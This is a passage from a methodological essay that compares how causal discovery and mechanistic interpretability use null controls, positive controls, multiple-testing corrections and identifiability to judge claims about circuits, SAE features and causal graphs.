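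The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences are weak evidence that the network copies rare and common tokens in different ways. Edges found for only one band also improved performance on the others, and the edges shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Repeated searches within the same band also returned different circuits.

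As a positive control, the researchers trained small networks to copy a token after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these networks, direct ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the researchers' method detected the difference. The negative result for token frequency is therefore unlikely to mean that the method cannot detect separate mechanisms, though the method could have missed very small effects.

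Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common shortcut inflates faithfulness. Many studies keep all outgoing edges of each selected component, not just the edges the search selected. Keeping the extra edges raised the measured accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a single circuit is a single mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for a single circuit on a mixture of two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. The table shows faithfulness for Llama-3.1-8B.

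| Prompts used to find the circuit | Addition | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was faithful to both tasks, although neither single-task circuit worked on the other task. Most of the mixed circuit's edges came from one or both of the single-task circuits, so it appears to combine two mechanisms, though its high faithfulness does not show this.

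The same could happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. The share of edges that two circuits had in common predicted transfer poorly, with a median of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.45 for those that did not transfer at all.

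These failures are suggestive, but the researchers estimated chance variation by resampling only the test prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search and found that its results also vary. Repeating the search on each variant would show how many of the failures come from that variation.

### What researchers can claim about a circuit

The evidence supports the claim that the edges in the best-known circuits matter more to the behaviour than the same number of edges chosen at random from the rest of the network. It does not show that any of these circuits is the complete or only mechanism. Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network's behaviour, since several explanations can serve that purpose. Someone who wants to know how the network works should report all the circuits that fit equally well.

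Random circuits come from the same trained network as the candidate, so they test the choice of edges but not whether the search would have found an equally faithful circuit without training. Testing that requires running the same search on randomised networks. A random network doesn't name the right person in an IOI prompt, so the search would be for a circuit that reproduces the network's meaningless predictions. If these circuits were as faithful as circuits of the same size from the trained network, high faithfulness would not be evidence of a learned mechanism.

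## What a passed null test leaves unproved

A causal discovery method that returned an empty graph for every dataset would pass every test on unrelated variables but would be useless. Researchers therefore also need to know a method's power, the probability that it reports something that is present.

Researchers can estimate a method's power with positive controls, but the estimate applies only to effects about as strong as those in the controls. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, simulated a t-test on two groups of 16 observations whose true means were one standard deviation apart. At the 0.05 level, the test found the difference 78% of the time. If the means were only half a standard deviation apart, the power would fall below 30%, but the test would still give false positives on 5% of null datasets.

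A positive control can also reveal that an experiment is uninformative. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, an October 2026 preprint, describes an attempt to test SHAPE, a tool that tracks how a language model's written reasoning moves between interpretations of a maths problem. The team compared real reasoning with three nulls, including the same steps in shuffled order. The tool hardly distinguished them (AUROC 0.52 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance), which looked like a failure of the tool. But it also missed the positive control, which joined two solutions so that the reasoning restarted (AUROC 0.39). The team had used a smaller language model than the tool's developers had, and this model gave nearly all the reasoning the same label. The experiment was therefore not evidence against the original tool.

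### When true findings are rare

Even a method with a low type I error rate and good power can produce mostly false findings if few of the relations it tests for exist. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 SAE features for a relation to some concept, and 100 of them have it. With a threshold of 0.05 and a power of 0.8, the test finds 80 of the 100. It also reports 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 false positives, so 86% of its 575 findings are false. Colquhoun uses the same numbers to show why a reasonable-looking dementia test would be a poor way to screen a whole population.

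Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives the general formula. If R is the ratio of true to null candidates, then

share of findings that are true = (power × R) / (power × R + type I error rate)

A finding is more likely true than false only if power × R exceeds the type I error rate. In the example, R is 100/9,900, so power × R is about 0.008, well below the error rate of 0.05. The next table varies the assumptions.

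| True candidates among 10,000 | Type I error rate | Power | True findings | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 80 | 495 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 20 | 495 | 96% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.8 | 80 | 10 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 800 | 450 | 36% |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 4,000 | 250 | 6% |

A null dataset would give the same 5% error rate in four of these five cases, although the share of false findings ranges from 6% to 96%. A stricter threshold helps but usually lowers power unless the researcher also collects more data. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the share of false findings directly if the p-values are valid.

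A small null test cannot show that a method's type I error rate is low enough for a large search with few true candidates. If 100 of 10,000 candidates are true and power is 0.8, keeping the share of false findings at 5% requires an error rate of about 0.0004 or less. If none of n independent null candidates passes, the researcher can rule out error rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above the required level would therefore take about 7,000 null candidates.

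In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agree that the probability of a hypothesis depends on much more than the p-value. But they reject Ioannidis's proof that most published findings are false, because under his model even a meta-analysis provides only modest evidence. Their objection does not affect the arithmetic above, which describes the average finding, but a feature with a p-value of one in a billion is far more credible than one that barely passes the threshold.

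### Descriptive tests and consequence tests

The false findings discussed so far come from chance. Others arise because a test measures something different from what the researcher claims, so *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* separates two kinds of test. A descriptive test measures the property that defines a candidate, such as whether a feature is mostly active just before a certain word. A consequence test checks something that should follow if the interpretation is right, such as whether removing the feature makes the network worse at predicting that word.

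The preprint defines three rates:

- The null acceptance rate (NAR) is the share of null candidates that pass the descriptive test.
- The positive acceptance rate (PAR) is the share of known genuine candidates that pass the descriptive test.
- The consequence agreement rate (CAR) is the share of candidates passing the descriptive test, leaving out the nulls, that also pass the consequence test.

The NAR and PAR resemble the type I error rate and power, but they are calculated from candidates that the researchers chose, so adding easy nulls lowers the NAR without improving the test. The CAR depends on how many candidates are genuine and on the consequence test's errors.

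### An empty model that predicts perfectly

The preprint's first example comes from physics, where researchers often replace a complicated system with a few summary variables. A standard requirement is closure, which means the future values of these variables can be predicted from their current values, without the full state. A reduction that maps every state to zero meets this requirement perfectly, because zero is always followed by zero.

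The team tried this empty reduction on 129 chaotic systems from a public benchmark, and it passed closure on 124. The other five failed numerically because the software had to evaluate the system's equations where they are undefined. A version that avoided this step passed on all 129.

The team then added a second requirement, that the reduction preserve chosen observable quantities. It reconstructs these observables from the summary variables and calculates

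score = 1 − (squared reconstruction error) / (squared variation of the observables around their mean)

Both terms are weighted so that the score does not depend on units, and a score above 0.5 passes. A reduction that keeps everything scores 1. If an observable takes the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often, a model that always returns 2 scores 0, and one that always returns 0 scores below 0. The empty reduction failed on all 129 systems.

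A stricter test could also reject good reductions, so the team built 24 systems, each with a known slow part worth keeping and a fast part that dies away. Each system had three null reductions: an empty one, a random one and one that kept only the fast part. The closure requirement alone accepted 47 of the 72 nulls, partly because a motion that has died away is easy to predict. The two requirements together accepted all 24 true reductions and none of the nulls.

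When the team's algorithm had to estimate the reduction, only 17 of 24 passed. The combined test is so sensitive to error that it rejected true reductions tilted by only 2 to 5 degrees. On the 129 chaotic systems, the algorithm's own candidates all failed closure, so the combined test accepted nothing, and a method that never reports anything would have had the same result. The team attributes the failures to the algorithm finding only linear reductions, which do not suit these systems. The benchmark therefore shows that closure is insufficient, but not that the combined test can recognise a good reduction of a realistic system.

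The preprint's three other physics examples also use constructed cases:

- Five changes to a model's parameters appeared to have no observable effect. Only one was truly redundant, and the other four were symmetries with conserved quantities that a simplified model should keep.
- A comparison of structure accepted two of six invalid transfers of a conservation law from one system to another. Checking the law in the second system rejected all six and kept six valid transfers.
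- An algorithm inferred an unseen quantity from an imbalance between inputs and outputs. It estimated a hidden charge at 1.192, close to the true value of 1.200.

The last example also shows that avoiding false positives can mean missing real effects. To ignore calibration errors of 2.5% and 5%, the team required an imbalance of more than 6% of the input. The algorithm then missed real hidden quantities of 2.5% and 5%, although these were 16 and 31 standard errors from zero.

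### A similarity score that ignores the mapping

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in another. Researchers sometimes claim more specifically that a particular map translates network A's activations into network B's. CKA cannot test this claim because its calculation does not include the map.

The team fitted maps between Pythia models of different sizes, then rotated the maps at random. On new text, the original maps had a median R² of 0.82 and the rotated maps had a median of −0.96, which is worse than always predicting the mean. CKA was 0.61 for both sets of maps.

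The descriptive test accepted a map if either R² or CKA exceeded 0.5. Twelve of 20 nulls passed, all because of CKA. R² alone would have accepted only two. The result is a good reason not to use CKA as evidence for a particular map, but it gives little reason not to test maps by how well they predict new activations.

In the consequence test, the team changed an activation in A, used the map to make the corresponding change in B, and compared the effects on the two networks' outputs. The effects had a median correlation of 0.80 for the genuine maps and about zero for the nulls. All four genuine maps passed and every null failed. In ESM-2 models, which process protein sequences instead of text, 12 of 15 nulls passed the descriptive test, but none passed both tests. All six positive controls passed, but three of them mapped a layer to itself and could have failed only through a programming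 error.

### Enriched features and their effects

In the SAE experiment, by contrast, every null failed the descriptive test. That test measures enrichment, which is how much more often a token comes next when a feature is active than in the text overall. A feature passes if its enrichment exceeds 4. The team trained SAEs on four layers of Pythia models and tried four nulls on each: a random direction, a feature with its coordinates shuffled, a feature with added noise and a feature that was almost never active.

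The NAR was 0 out of 16, but none of the nulls came close to passing. Their enrichment was at most 1.2, and in the preprint's words, "this suite tests little". The noisy copies were meant to resemble real features but kept almost none of the originals' enrichment of 137 to 187. In an earlier run that defined concepts differently, one noisy copy had an enrichment of 69 and passed. Even if the 16 nulls were independent random draws, zero passes would be consistent with an error rate of up to 17%.

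The consequence test removes a feature's contribution and measures how much the network's prediction loss rises. It compares the places where the feature's associated token comes next with all other places:

S = (rise for the associated token − rise elsewhere) / standard error of the difference

The feature counts as supported if S exceeds 1.96 and the loss for the token rises. For example, the difference between rises of 0.30 and 0.05, divided by a standard error of 0.10, gives S = 2.5. The team also tested control features on the same token that were about as active as the selected feature but associated with other tokens.

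The team could evaluate 405 of the 600 most enriched features (150 from each layer). Ablation supported 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The control figure combines three controls per feature. Using only the first gives 2%, close to what a threshold of 1.96 produces by chance. Enrichment is therefore informative about a feature's effect, although ablation did not support more than half of the evaluated features.

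The CAR of 0.45 depends on which features the team counted. It excludes 191 features that were untestable because their token was too rare in the text reserved for the intervention. Of these, 118 shared one token, the "send" in "Townsend", which had occurred in a single article. Counting the untestable features as unsupported lowers the CAR to 0.31. The CAR also fell from 0.55 for the ten most enriched features per layer to 0.45 for the top 150. Between 605 and 1,453 features per layer passed the enrichment test, so the CAR for all of them could be lower still.

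### How much the consequence test misses

An unsupported feature may have no specific effect, or the consequence test may have missed one. To check the test's sensitivity, the team used a positive control for each feature. This was the direction in which a small change to the activations most raises the network's score for the associated token. Removing that direction should make the network worse at predicting the token.

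| Layer | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong sign | Enriched features supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.42 |

A wrong sign means that removing the direction harmed predictions of the token less than it harmed other predictions. This can happen if the activations point away from the direction, because removing a negative contribution raises the token's score. In the last row, the test supported six times as many ordinary features as positive controls. The controls evidently did not have their intended effect, so they cannot show how sensitive the test is in that layer.

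The controls worked in both layers of the smaller model, where the test detected 90% of them and supported 40% of the enriched features. If the test also detected 90% of the features with a real effect, about 44% of the enriched features would have one (0.40/0.90). But the test is probably less sensitive to ordinary features, because the control directions were chosen for their large effect. The team also used the same score to decide where the controls were valid and whether the test had detected them.

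The hydra effect, in which other components take over from a disabled one, can also cause misses. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation in several models, though it is noisy. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) adds that a single deletion cannot show whether another component has switched on or is responding in proportion to the change. An SAE may also split a concept across several features. *Many Are My Names* (2026) warns that the other features may still carry the concept after one is removed, and uses steering instead.

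The October preprint also reports the reverse intervention, activating each feature where it was normally inactive. This supported 65% of the 405 features, including 100 of the 222 that ablation had not supported. Neither intervention supported 30% of the features. The activation test had no matched controls, so some of its support may not be specific to the feature.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, shows that removing an SAE feature and steering along its direction can give different results. Bal trained SAEs on a small artificial network with 22 well-represented features whose directions were known. A learned direction counted as a match if its cosine similarity with the true one, ignoring sign, was at least 0.90. If the network represents two features in exactly opposite directions, one SAE feature therefore matches both, but it is active for only one of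 them. Removing it when the other is present changes nothing, although steering along its direction still affects the output.

In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched features were never active when the true feature was present, compared with 17 in a poor one. Bal found the same failure in 1 of 7 matched features in an SAE for GPT-2 small. These counts are small and come from a single independent researcher, but the failures in the artificial network are easy to verify because its feature directions are known.

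### Support from other experiments

Other teams have found the same gap between what activates a feature and what the feature does. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored SAE features in two Gemma models separately on how well they matched their input tokens and how well they promoted related output tokens. Few features scored highly on both. High input scores typically occurred in early layers and high output scores in late ones. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

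Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that scores based only on activations and outputs generally cannot determine the effect of an intervention. In one of their examples, a network stores the same value in two places, but its output depends only on the second. A probe on the first place predicts the output perfectly, yet changing the value there has no effect. Observing more ordinary inputs would not help, because the two values never differ.

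Guo and colleagues used four language models, each with an SAE, to compare two ways of predicting whether removing a feature would raise or lower the network's score for an answer. Gradients, which measure the network's local sensitivity, gave the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, and linear probes in 17% to 35%. The probes did worse than chance partly because they used only the last token and so predicted no effect for features that were never active there. Guo and colleagues counted each of these predictions as wrong. Gradients are reliable only for moderate changes. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient prediction was usually far off.

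### Choices, small samples and replication

The October preprint is unusually open about changes its team made after seeing results. The first nulls for the mapping experiment all failed the descriptive test, so the team judged them too weak and replaced them with harder ones. This was reasonable, but it means the reported NAR partly reflects the team's search for nulls that would pass. In the SAE experiment, the team fixed the main comparison in advance but revised the method after the first run. That run had already given a CAR of 0.46 and a control rate of 0.07, so the conclusion does not depend on the revisions.

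The models were also small, with at most 410 million parameters for text and 150 million for proteins. Findings by Guo and colleagues and by Arad and colleagues make the general gap more credible, but both groups used other methods and did not repeat these experiments. As of early October 2026, no one had independently replicated the preprint's rates.

Replication matters most when true findings are rare. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of links between genes and common diseases. Of the 166 associations that had been studied at least three times, only 6 replicated consistently. Suppose a second team tests all 575 findings from the earlier example on new data, with the same threshold and power. About 64 true and 25 false findings would pass again, and the share of false ones would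 fall from 86% to 28%. This assumes that the two tests make independent errors. If both use a score that does not depend on the claim, as CKA does not depend on the map, the same false findings will pass twice.

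## Which criteria serve both fields

A causal discovery researcher usually has a fixed dataset and does not know the mechanism that produced it, whereas an interpretability researcher has the whole mechanism, down to every weight, and wants a shorter description of it. The same criterion can therefore catch different mistakes in the two fields.

| Criterion | In causal discovery | In interpretability | Does it transfer? |
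|---|---|---|---|
| Match the null to the answer's complexity | Random graphs with as many links | Random circuits with as many edges, control tasks for the same probe, SAE features that are equally active | Yes |
| Measure error rates on nulls | False links among unrelated variables | How often null features or randomised networks pass | Partly, since a finding in a randomised network may be true |
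| Correct for many tests | Across pairs of variables | Across layers, features or behaviours | Yes, if the p-values are valid |
| Use positive controls | Simulated data with known links | Networks compiled from a known program | Yes |
| Predict unseen interventions | Rarely possible, so researchers predict a withheld relation instead | Easy, but interventions can create unnatural states | Yes, and it is more practical in networks |
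| Check stability across subsets | Graphs learned from subsets of the variables | Circuits found on subsets of the prompts or components | Weakly, since two different circuits can both be valid |
| Report all answers that fit | Markov equivalence classes | Sets of circuits | In principle, but nobody can list them all for a large network |

Error rates on nulls and positive controls can take the same form in both fields. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, for example, applies the same three acceptance rates to physical models and neural networks.

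### Matching the null

Researchers need to match null and real interventions in size, just as they match the size of graphs or circuits. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests directions in a language model's activations that supposedly carry a cue. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the cue's direction had a substantial effect, but removing a direction fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it. The two edits changed the activations by similar amounts, so most of the effect was not specific to the cue. In a second experiment, which swapped activations between runs, every null edit was less than half as large as the cue's, so the nulls' small effects are weak evidence that the cue matters.

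The size of a circuit can be ambiguous. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a three-part circuit that stops matching the network if any one part is removed, but removing two particular parts together leaves a single part that matches perfectly. A search that removes one part at a time would stop at three parts, and the researcher would compare the circuit with random circuits that are also too large.

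### Correcting for many tests

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs one valid p-value per finding, which the PC algorithm does not supply. *Estimating and Controlling the False Discovery Rate for the PC Algorithm* (2016) explains that applying such a procedure to the p-values from all of PC's tests is not enough to control the false discovery rate. PC may test a pair of variables many times, and it keeps the link only if every test finds dependence.

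A cautious solution is to use the largest of a link's p-values. Suppose the two variables are in fact independent given some set of other variables, and PC has tested that set. The largest p-value is at least as high as the one from that test, so it falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. Knockoffs solve a similar problem for SAE features by producing one score per feature.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to claims about how a model behaves. It studies automated agents that look for patterns in a generative model's output, such as dishes for which the model writes longer recipes in French than in English. These agents can mistake a few striking examples for a general pattern. Across two text tasks and three image tasks, existing methods had false discovery rates from about 0.4 to nearly 1.

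Their first remedy splits the available queries in half:

1. The agent uses the first half to propose patterns.
2. A statistical test checks each pattern on fresh output from the second half and gives a p-value.
3. A formula converts each p-value into an e-value, E = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. If the null hypothesis is true, an e-value is at most 1 on average, so a high one is evidence of a real pattern.
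4. The researcher sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest rank k at which k × E is at least K/α. Here K is the maximum number of patterns and α is the target false discovery rate. Everything up to that rank counts as a finding.

This procedure, called eBH, keeps its guarantee however strongly the tests depend on one another, which is useful here because an agent may propose many overlapping patterns. But it requires stronger evidence. With κ = 0.5, K = 10 and α = 0.1, a single finding needs an e-value of 100, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.000025, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg would require only 0.01. Madras and colleagues used a less strict version of eBH, which lowered the false discovery rate to about the 10% target but lost 36% of the true discoveries on average.

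The second method, DISCO, tests patterns over several rounds and multiplies the e-values from each round. It makes more true discoveries because its threshold depends on the number of patterns it tested, not on a maximum fixed in advance. To preserve the guarantee, DISCO stops testing a pattern after a set number of rounds or once the pattern's e-value is high enough. The agent also chooses the next pattern from a coarse summary of the evidence, without seeing the model's outputs.

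No complete list of a model's true behaviours exists, so the team estimated false discovery rates by retesting each reported pattern on 100 new queries. On some tasks, the estimate for existing methods with eBH was still above the target, possibly because some proposed patterns were not properly testable. A pattern may also fail to hold for prompts written differently.

The transfer works well because researchers can query a model repeatedly and get independent answers. A causal discovery researcher with a single fixed dataset would have to split it and lose statistical power. The guarantee covers only the model's behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it.

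### Markov equivalence

Correcting for many tests cannot help when several answers predict the same observations. In causal discovery, two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences. Suppose that X and Z are each linked to Y but not to each other. There are four possible graphs:

| Graph | Are X and Z independent? | Are they independent given Y? | What changes if a researcher sets Y? |
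|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | No | Yes | Z |
| X ← Y ← Z | No | Yes | X |
| X ← Y → Z | No | Yes | X and Z |
| X → Y ← Z | Yes | No | Neither |

The first three graphs are Markov equivalent, so no amount of observational data can separate them without a further assumption, such as non-Gaussian noise. PC therefore returns X – Y – Z with no arrowheads. The fourth graph implies different independences, so PC can draw both arrows. An intervention on Y would distinguish all four.

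Two DAGs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. A single partly directed graph can therefore represent a whole class, and a researcher can report every answer that fits without listing each one. The 25 DAGs on three variables form only 11 classes.

### Sets of circuits

Interpretability has no comparable summary for circuits. Méloux and colleagues found that papers on circuits usually refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour without stating the assumption that there is only one. In one of their searches, they could map four of 56 logic formulas for XOR onto the same small network.

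In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit for indirect object identification, then searched for an alternative with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two. Each ranked the correct name higher on every prompt when the rest of the network was set to zero. They also found a working circuit with only three edges, and could still find good circuits after removing any one of the three.

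Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. Petersen's urn formula gives the overlap expected by chance if one circuit is treated as the true graph. GPT-2 has about 32,500 possible edges, so random sets of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, the sizes of the two circuits, would share 1,158 × 1,289/32,500 ≈ 46 edges on average. The circuits share about twice as many despite the penalty, although the overlap is still small.

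The experiment is good evidence that the search has no unique answer. It is weaker evidence for the team's further claim that several mechanisms coexist in normal use, because the rest of the network is never zero then. Removing either circuit also reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly the same as guessing between two names, so the other circuit evidently did not do the task under those conditions, even though over 90% of its edges were still in place.

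Even a single circuit has more than one correct interpretation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers can describe a circuit at different levels of detail, and that the circuit itself is a trivial interpretation. A report that lists all the explanations that fit therefore has to state which kinds of explanation it covers.

### A shared framework

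*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a way to state these choices. It defines an interpretability task by three things:

- a distribution of causal questions, such as what the network would output if a certain component had the value 1
- a class of allowed explanations, such as circuits or linear probes
- an error measure for comparing an explanation's answers with the true ones

The risk of an explanation is its average error over the questions. Several existing scores fit this definition. For example, interchange-intervention accuracy is 1 minus the risk when the questions are interchange interventions and each wrong answer counts as an error of 1. A task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest risk, up to stated symmetries.

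The framework also fits the three-variable example. Suppose the true graph is X → Y → Z, the allowed explanations are the four graphs in the table, and the questions are the two about independence. The first three graphs have a risk of 0 and the fourth has a risk of 1, so the task is not identifiable. Adding a third question with equal weight, whether setting Y changes X, makes the task identifiable. The true graph still has a risk of 0, but the second and third graphs now each have a risk of 1/3 and the fourth has a risk of 2/3.

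*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends adding questions in this way mainly for circuits, where several pathways may each be sufficient for the behaviour. For probes, attribution methods and SAEs, it mainly recommends restricting the allowed explanations, for example by limiting a probe's capacity. Researchers can still choose a task that favours their preferred explanation, but if they report the choice, others can see it.

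### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the framework to separate four kinds of failure, all of which also occur in causal discovery.

| Failure | Example in causal discovery | Example in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result reflects limited data, random variation or uncorrected tests | The first round of PC leaves about 9.5 false links among 20 unrelated variables | Uncorrected tests find directions related to sentiment in a random BERT |
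| Misspecification: even the best allowed explanation fits poorly | Hidden causes link A to B, B to C and C to D, and no DAG on the four variables fits all the independences | A linear map cannot match an algorithm whose values the network encodes nonlinearly |
| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | X → Y → Z and its reverse imply the same independences | Two algorithms for XOR both match one network perfectly |
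| Mismatch between measure and claim | Y helps predict Z because a hidden cause affects Y first, and the analyst reports that Y causes Z | A probe reads sentiment from a network's activations, and the researcher reports that the network learned to compute it |

Corrections for multiple testing and larger samples reduce estimation error. Comparisons with randomised networks expose many cases where a measure does not support the claim based on it. None of these methods solves non-identifiability, described in the paper as the deepest problem. For misspecification, the paper recommends reporting how much error remains in the best explanation.

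Some researchers would object that these are faults of particular methods, and that better methods will fix them. The paper argues that the fixes so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies introduced case by case. It does not dispute the mechanistic realists' belief that a network implements one particular algorithm, but argues that they still need evidence that singles the algorithm out. It also partly accepts the proposal to use simplicity to choose between tied explanations, but simplicity cannot break every tie, as the two-pathway network showed.

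On another view, explanations are descriptive statistics with no causal content. According to the paper, this view is compatible with its framework for purely observational questions but inadequate for claims that a component carries out a certain step. Finally, pragmatic engineers judge explanations by their usefulness. The paper's reply is that without a null or an uncertainty estimate, apparent usefulness can also be an artefact. This is right, but the pragmatists' main point still holds, because a tool that clearly beats a fair baseline on new data is useful even if its explanation is only one of many that fit.

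### Testing an algorithm without the true graph

Misspecification is hard to detect in causal discovery because the true graph is usually unknown. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2024) proposes running the same algorithm on different subsets of the variables and checking whether its outputs could all come from one causal model.

Suppose the true graph is Z₂ → X → Y ← Z₁. Suppose also that Z₂ affects X only in ways that make no difference to Y, so Z₂ and Y are independent.

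- Given X, Y and Z₁, PC finds that X and Z₁ are independent and returns X → Y ← Z₁.
- Given X, Y and Z₂, PC finds that Y and Z₂ are independent and returns Y → X ← Z₂.

The two graphs show opposite causal directions between X and Y. More data would not reveal the problem, because each result is stable on its own subset.

Faller and colleagues turned such contradictions into a score and tested it on RCD, an algorithm that allows for hidden causes. Across 100 simulated datasets, the score had a partial correlation of 0.52 with the structural Hamming distance (SHD) from the true graph, adjusting for the graph's density. When they used the score to choose between two settings of RCD, they chose the more accurate one in 68% of the datasets and the less accurate one in 28%.

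A contradiction means that an assumption has failed or that the data are too limited. Consistency is weaker evidence, because an algorithm that always returned an empty graph would pass the version of the test that compares graphs, just as the empty physical model passed the closure test. Faller and colleagues give no threshold for an acceptable amount of contradiction.

Schkoda, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out*, address the missing threshold by adding a baseline. Their method works as follows:

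1. Choose two variables, X and Y. Run the algorithm once without Y and once without X.
2. Combine the two graphs to work out how X and Y must be related.
3. Use that relation to predict the correlation between X and Y, then compare the prediction with the correlation in the data.
4. Repeat with other pairs and average the errors.

Suppose there is one other variable, Z, and the run without Y returns X → Z while the run without X returns Z → Y. If X also affected Y directly, it would be a common cause of Z and Y, and the run without X would have shown a hidden cause. The full graph must therefore be X → Z → Y. In a linear model, if the correlation is 0.6 between X and Z and 0.5 between Z and Y, the predicted correlation between X and Y is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Without the graph, the two known correlations would allow any value from −0.39 to 0.99.

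If the runs return Z → X and Z → Y, Z may affect X and Y separately, or it may affect one through the other. The method can't make a prediction about X and Y in this case, so it skips the pair.

For larger graphs, the method predicts the correlation from the direct causes of X and Y in the learned graphs. The baseline uses the same number of other variables, chosen at random, so it matches the complexity of the causal prediction. An algorithm fails if its graphs do not predict better than the baseline. In the example above, Z is the only other variable, so the baseline would make the same prediction and the test would be uninformative.

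In simulations, the prediction error had a rank correlation with the SHD of 0.66 for DirectLiNGAM but only 0.23 for RCD. These correlations combine samples of 100 to 5,000 observations, so they may arise partly because both kinds of error shrink as the sample grows. With 5,000 observations, the method could make no prediction in 23% of the DirectLiNGAM runs and 3% of the RCD runs. The method predicts ordinary correlations, so a pass does not confirm what would happen under an intervention.

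### Do these tests have counterparts in networks?

Self-compatibility transfers poorly to circuits. It assumes that a single causal graph underlies all the subsets, so contradictory outputs cannot all be right. A network has a single computation graph, but a circuit is only part of it, and several different parts may reproduce the same behaviour. The two circuits from GPT-2 would fail a strict comparison of their edges, although each can do the task.

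The choice of variables is another obstacle. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) argues that choosing to study layers, attention heads or SAE features is a hypothesis, because a mechanism that involves few units of one kind may involve many of another. It also warns that averaging over varied prompts can blend several mechanisms into a description that fits none of them. Disagreement between circuits therefore justifies further tests but does not refute the circuits. A better check is whether they predict the same results for new interventions.

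A closer counterpart to leave-one-variable-out prediction is to withhold interventions instead of variables. For example, a researcher could disable components one at a time, fit an explanation to the results, and use it to predict the effect of disabling two at once. In the two-pathway network, disabling A or B alone changes nothing, so an explanation that adds up the separate effects would predict no change from disabling both. But disabling both makes the network's output wrong whenever X is 1. Random explanations of the same size could serve as the baseline.

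The withheld interventions should include more than one kind. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a comparison between patching that corrupts parts of a normal run and patching that restores parts of a corrupted run. If the behaviour needs every component in a chain, corrupting finds all of them, while restoring finds only the last. If any one of several parallel components is enough, restoring finds them all and corrupting does not.

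An intervention can also succeed through a route that the network does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case from Makelov and colleagues in which editing one direction changed a network's answer. Part of the direction tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other part affected the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first part to the second. Correctly predicting the effect of such an edit would not reveal the network's normal mechanism.

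### What does not transfer

The exact formulas for random graphs require a reference graph. Simulations provide one in causal discovery, but in interpretability only artificial cases such as compiled networks do. The formulas can still measure the overlap between two circuits, as with GPT-2, but that overlap does not show whether either is correct. There is no general formula for the faithfulness of a random circuit, so researchers have to draw random circuits and score them.

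Interpretability researchers can draw new weights for a network 100 times and intervene on any activation, whereas nobody can do the same to an economy or a human body. Gene knockout experiments come closest, but Schkoda and colleagues note that real interventions are expensive and may affect more than one variable, and that later work has disputed the accepted graph for the Sachs data. Causal discovery researchers therefore rely more on shuffled and simulated data.

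Empirical calibration is also hard to apply to interpretability. For a circuit, it would require dozens of components known to play no part in the behaviour, and researchers rarely know which components those are.

The most important difference between the fields is what their nulls rule out. Every causal link reported among unrelated variables is false, but a circuit found in a randomised network may be real, because changing an activation in an early layer changes the later layers and the output. The share of randomised networks in which a method finds a circuit is therefore an error rate only for the claim that training produced the circuit, not for the claim that the circuit affects the output.

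Even if a trained network outscores its randomised copies, the researcher still has to show that a particular component causes the behaviour. That requires intervening on the component in the trained network and comparing the effect with that of equally large changes elsewhere in the network.
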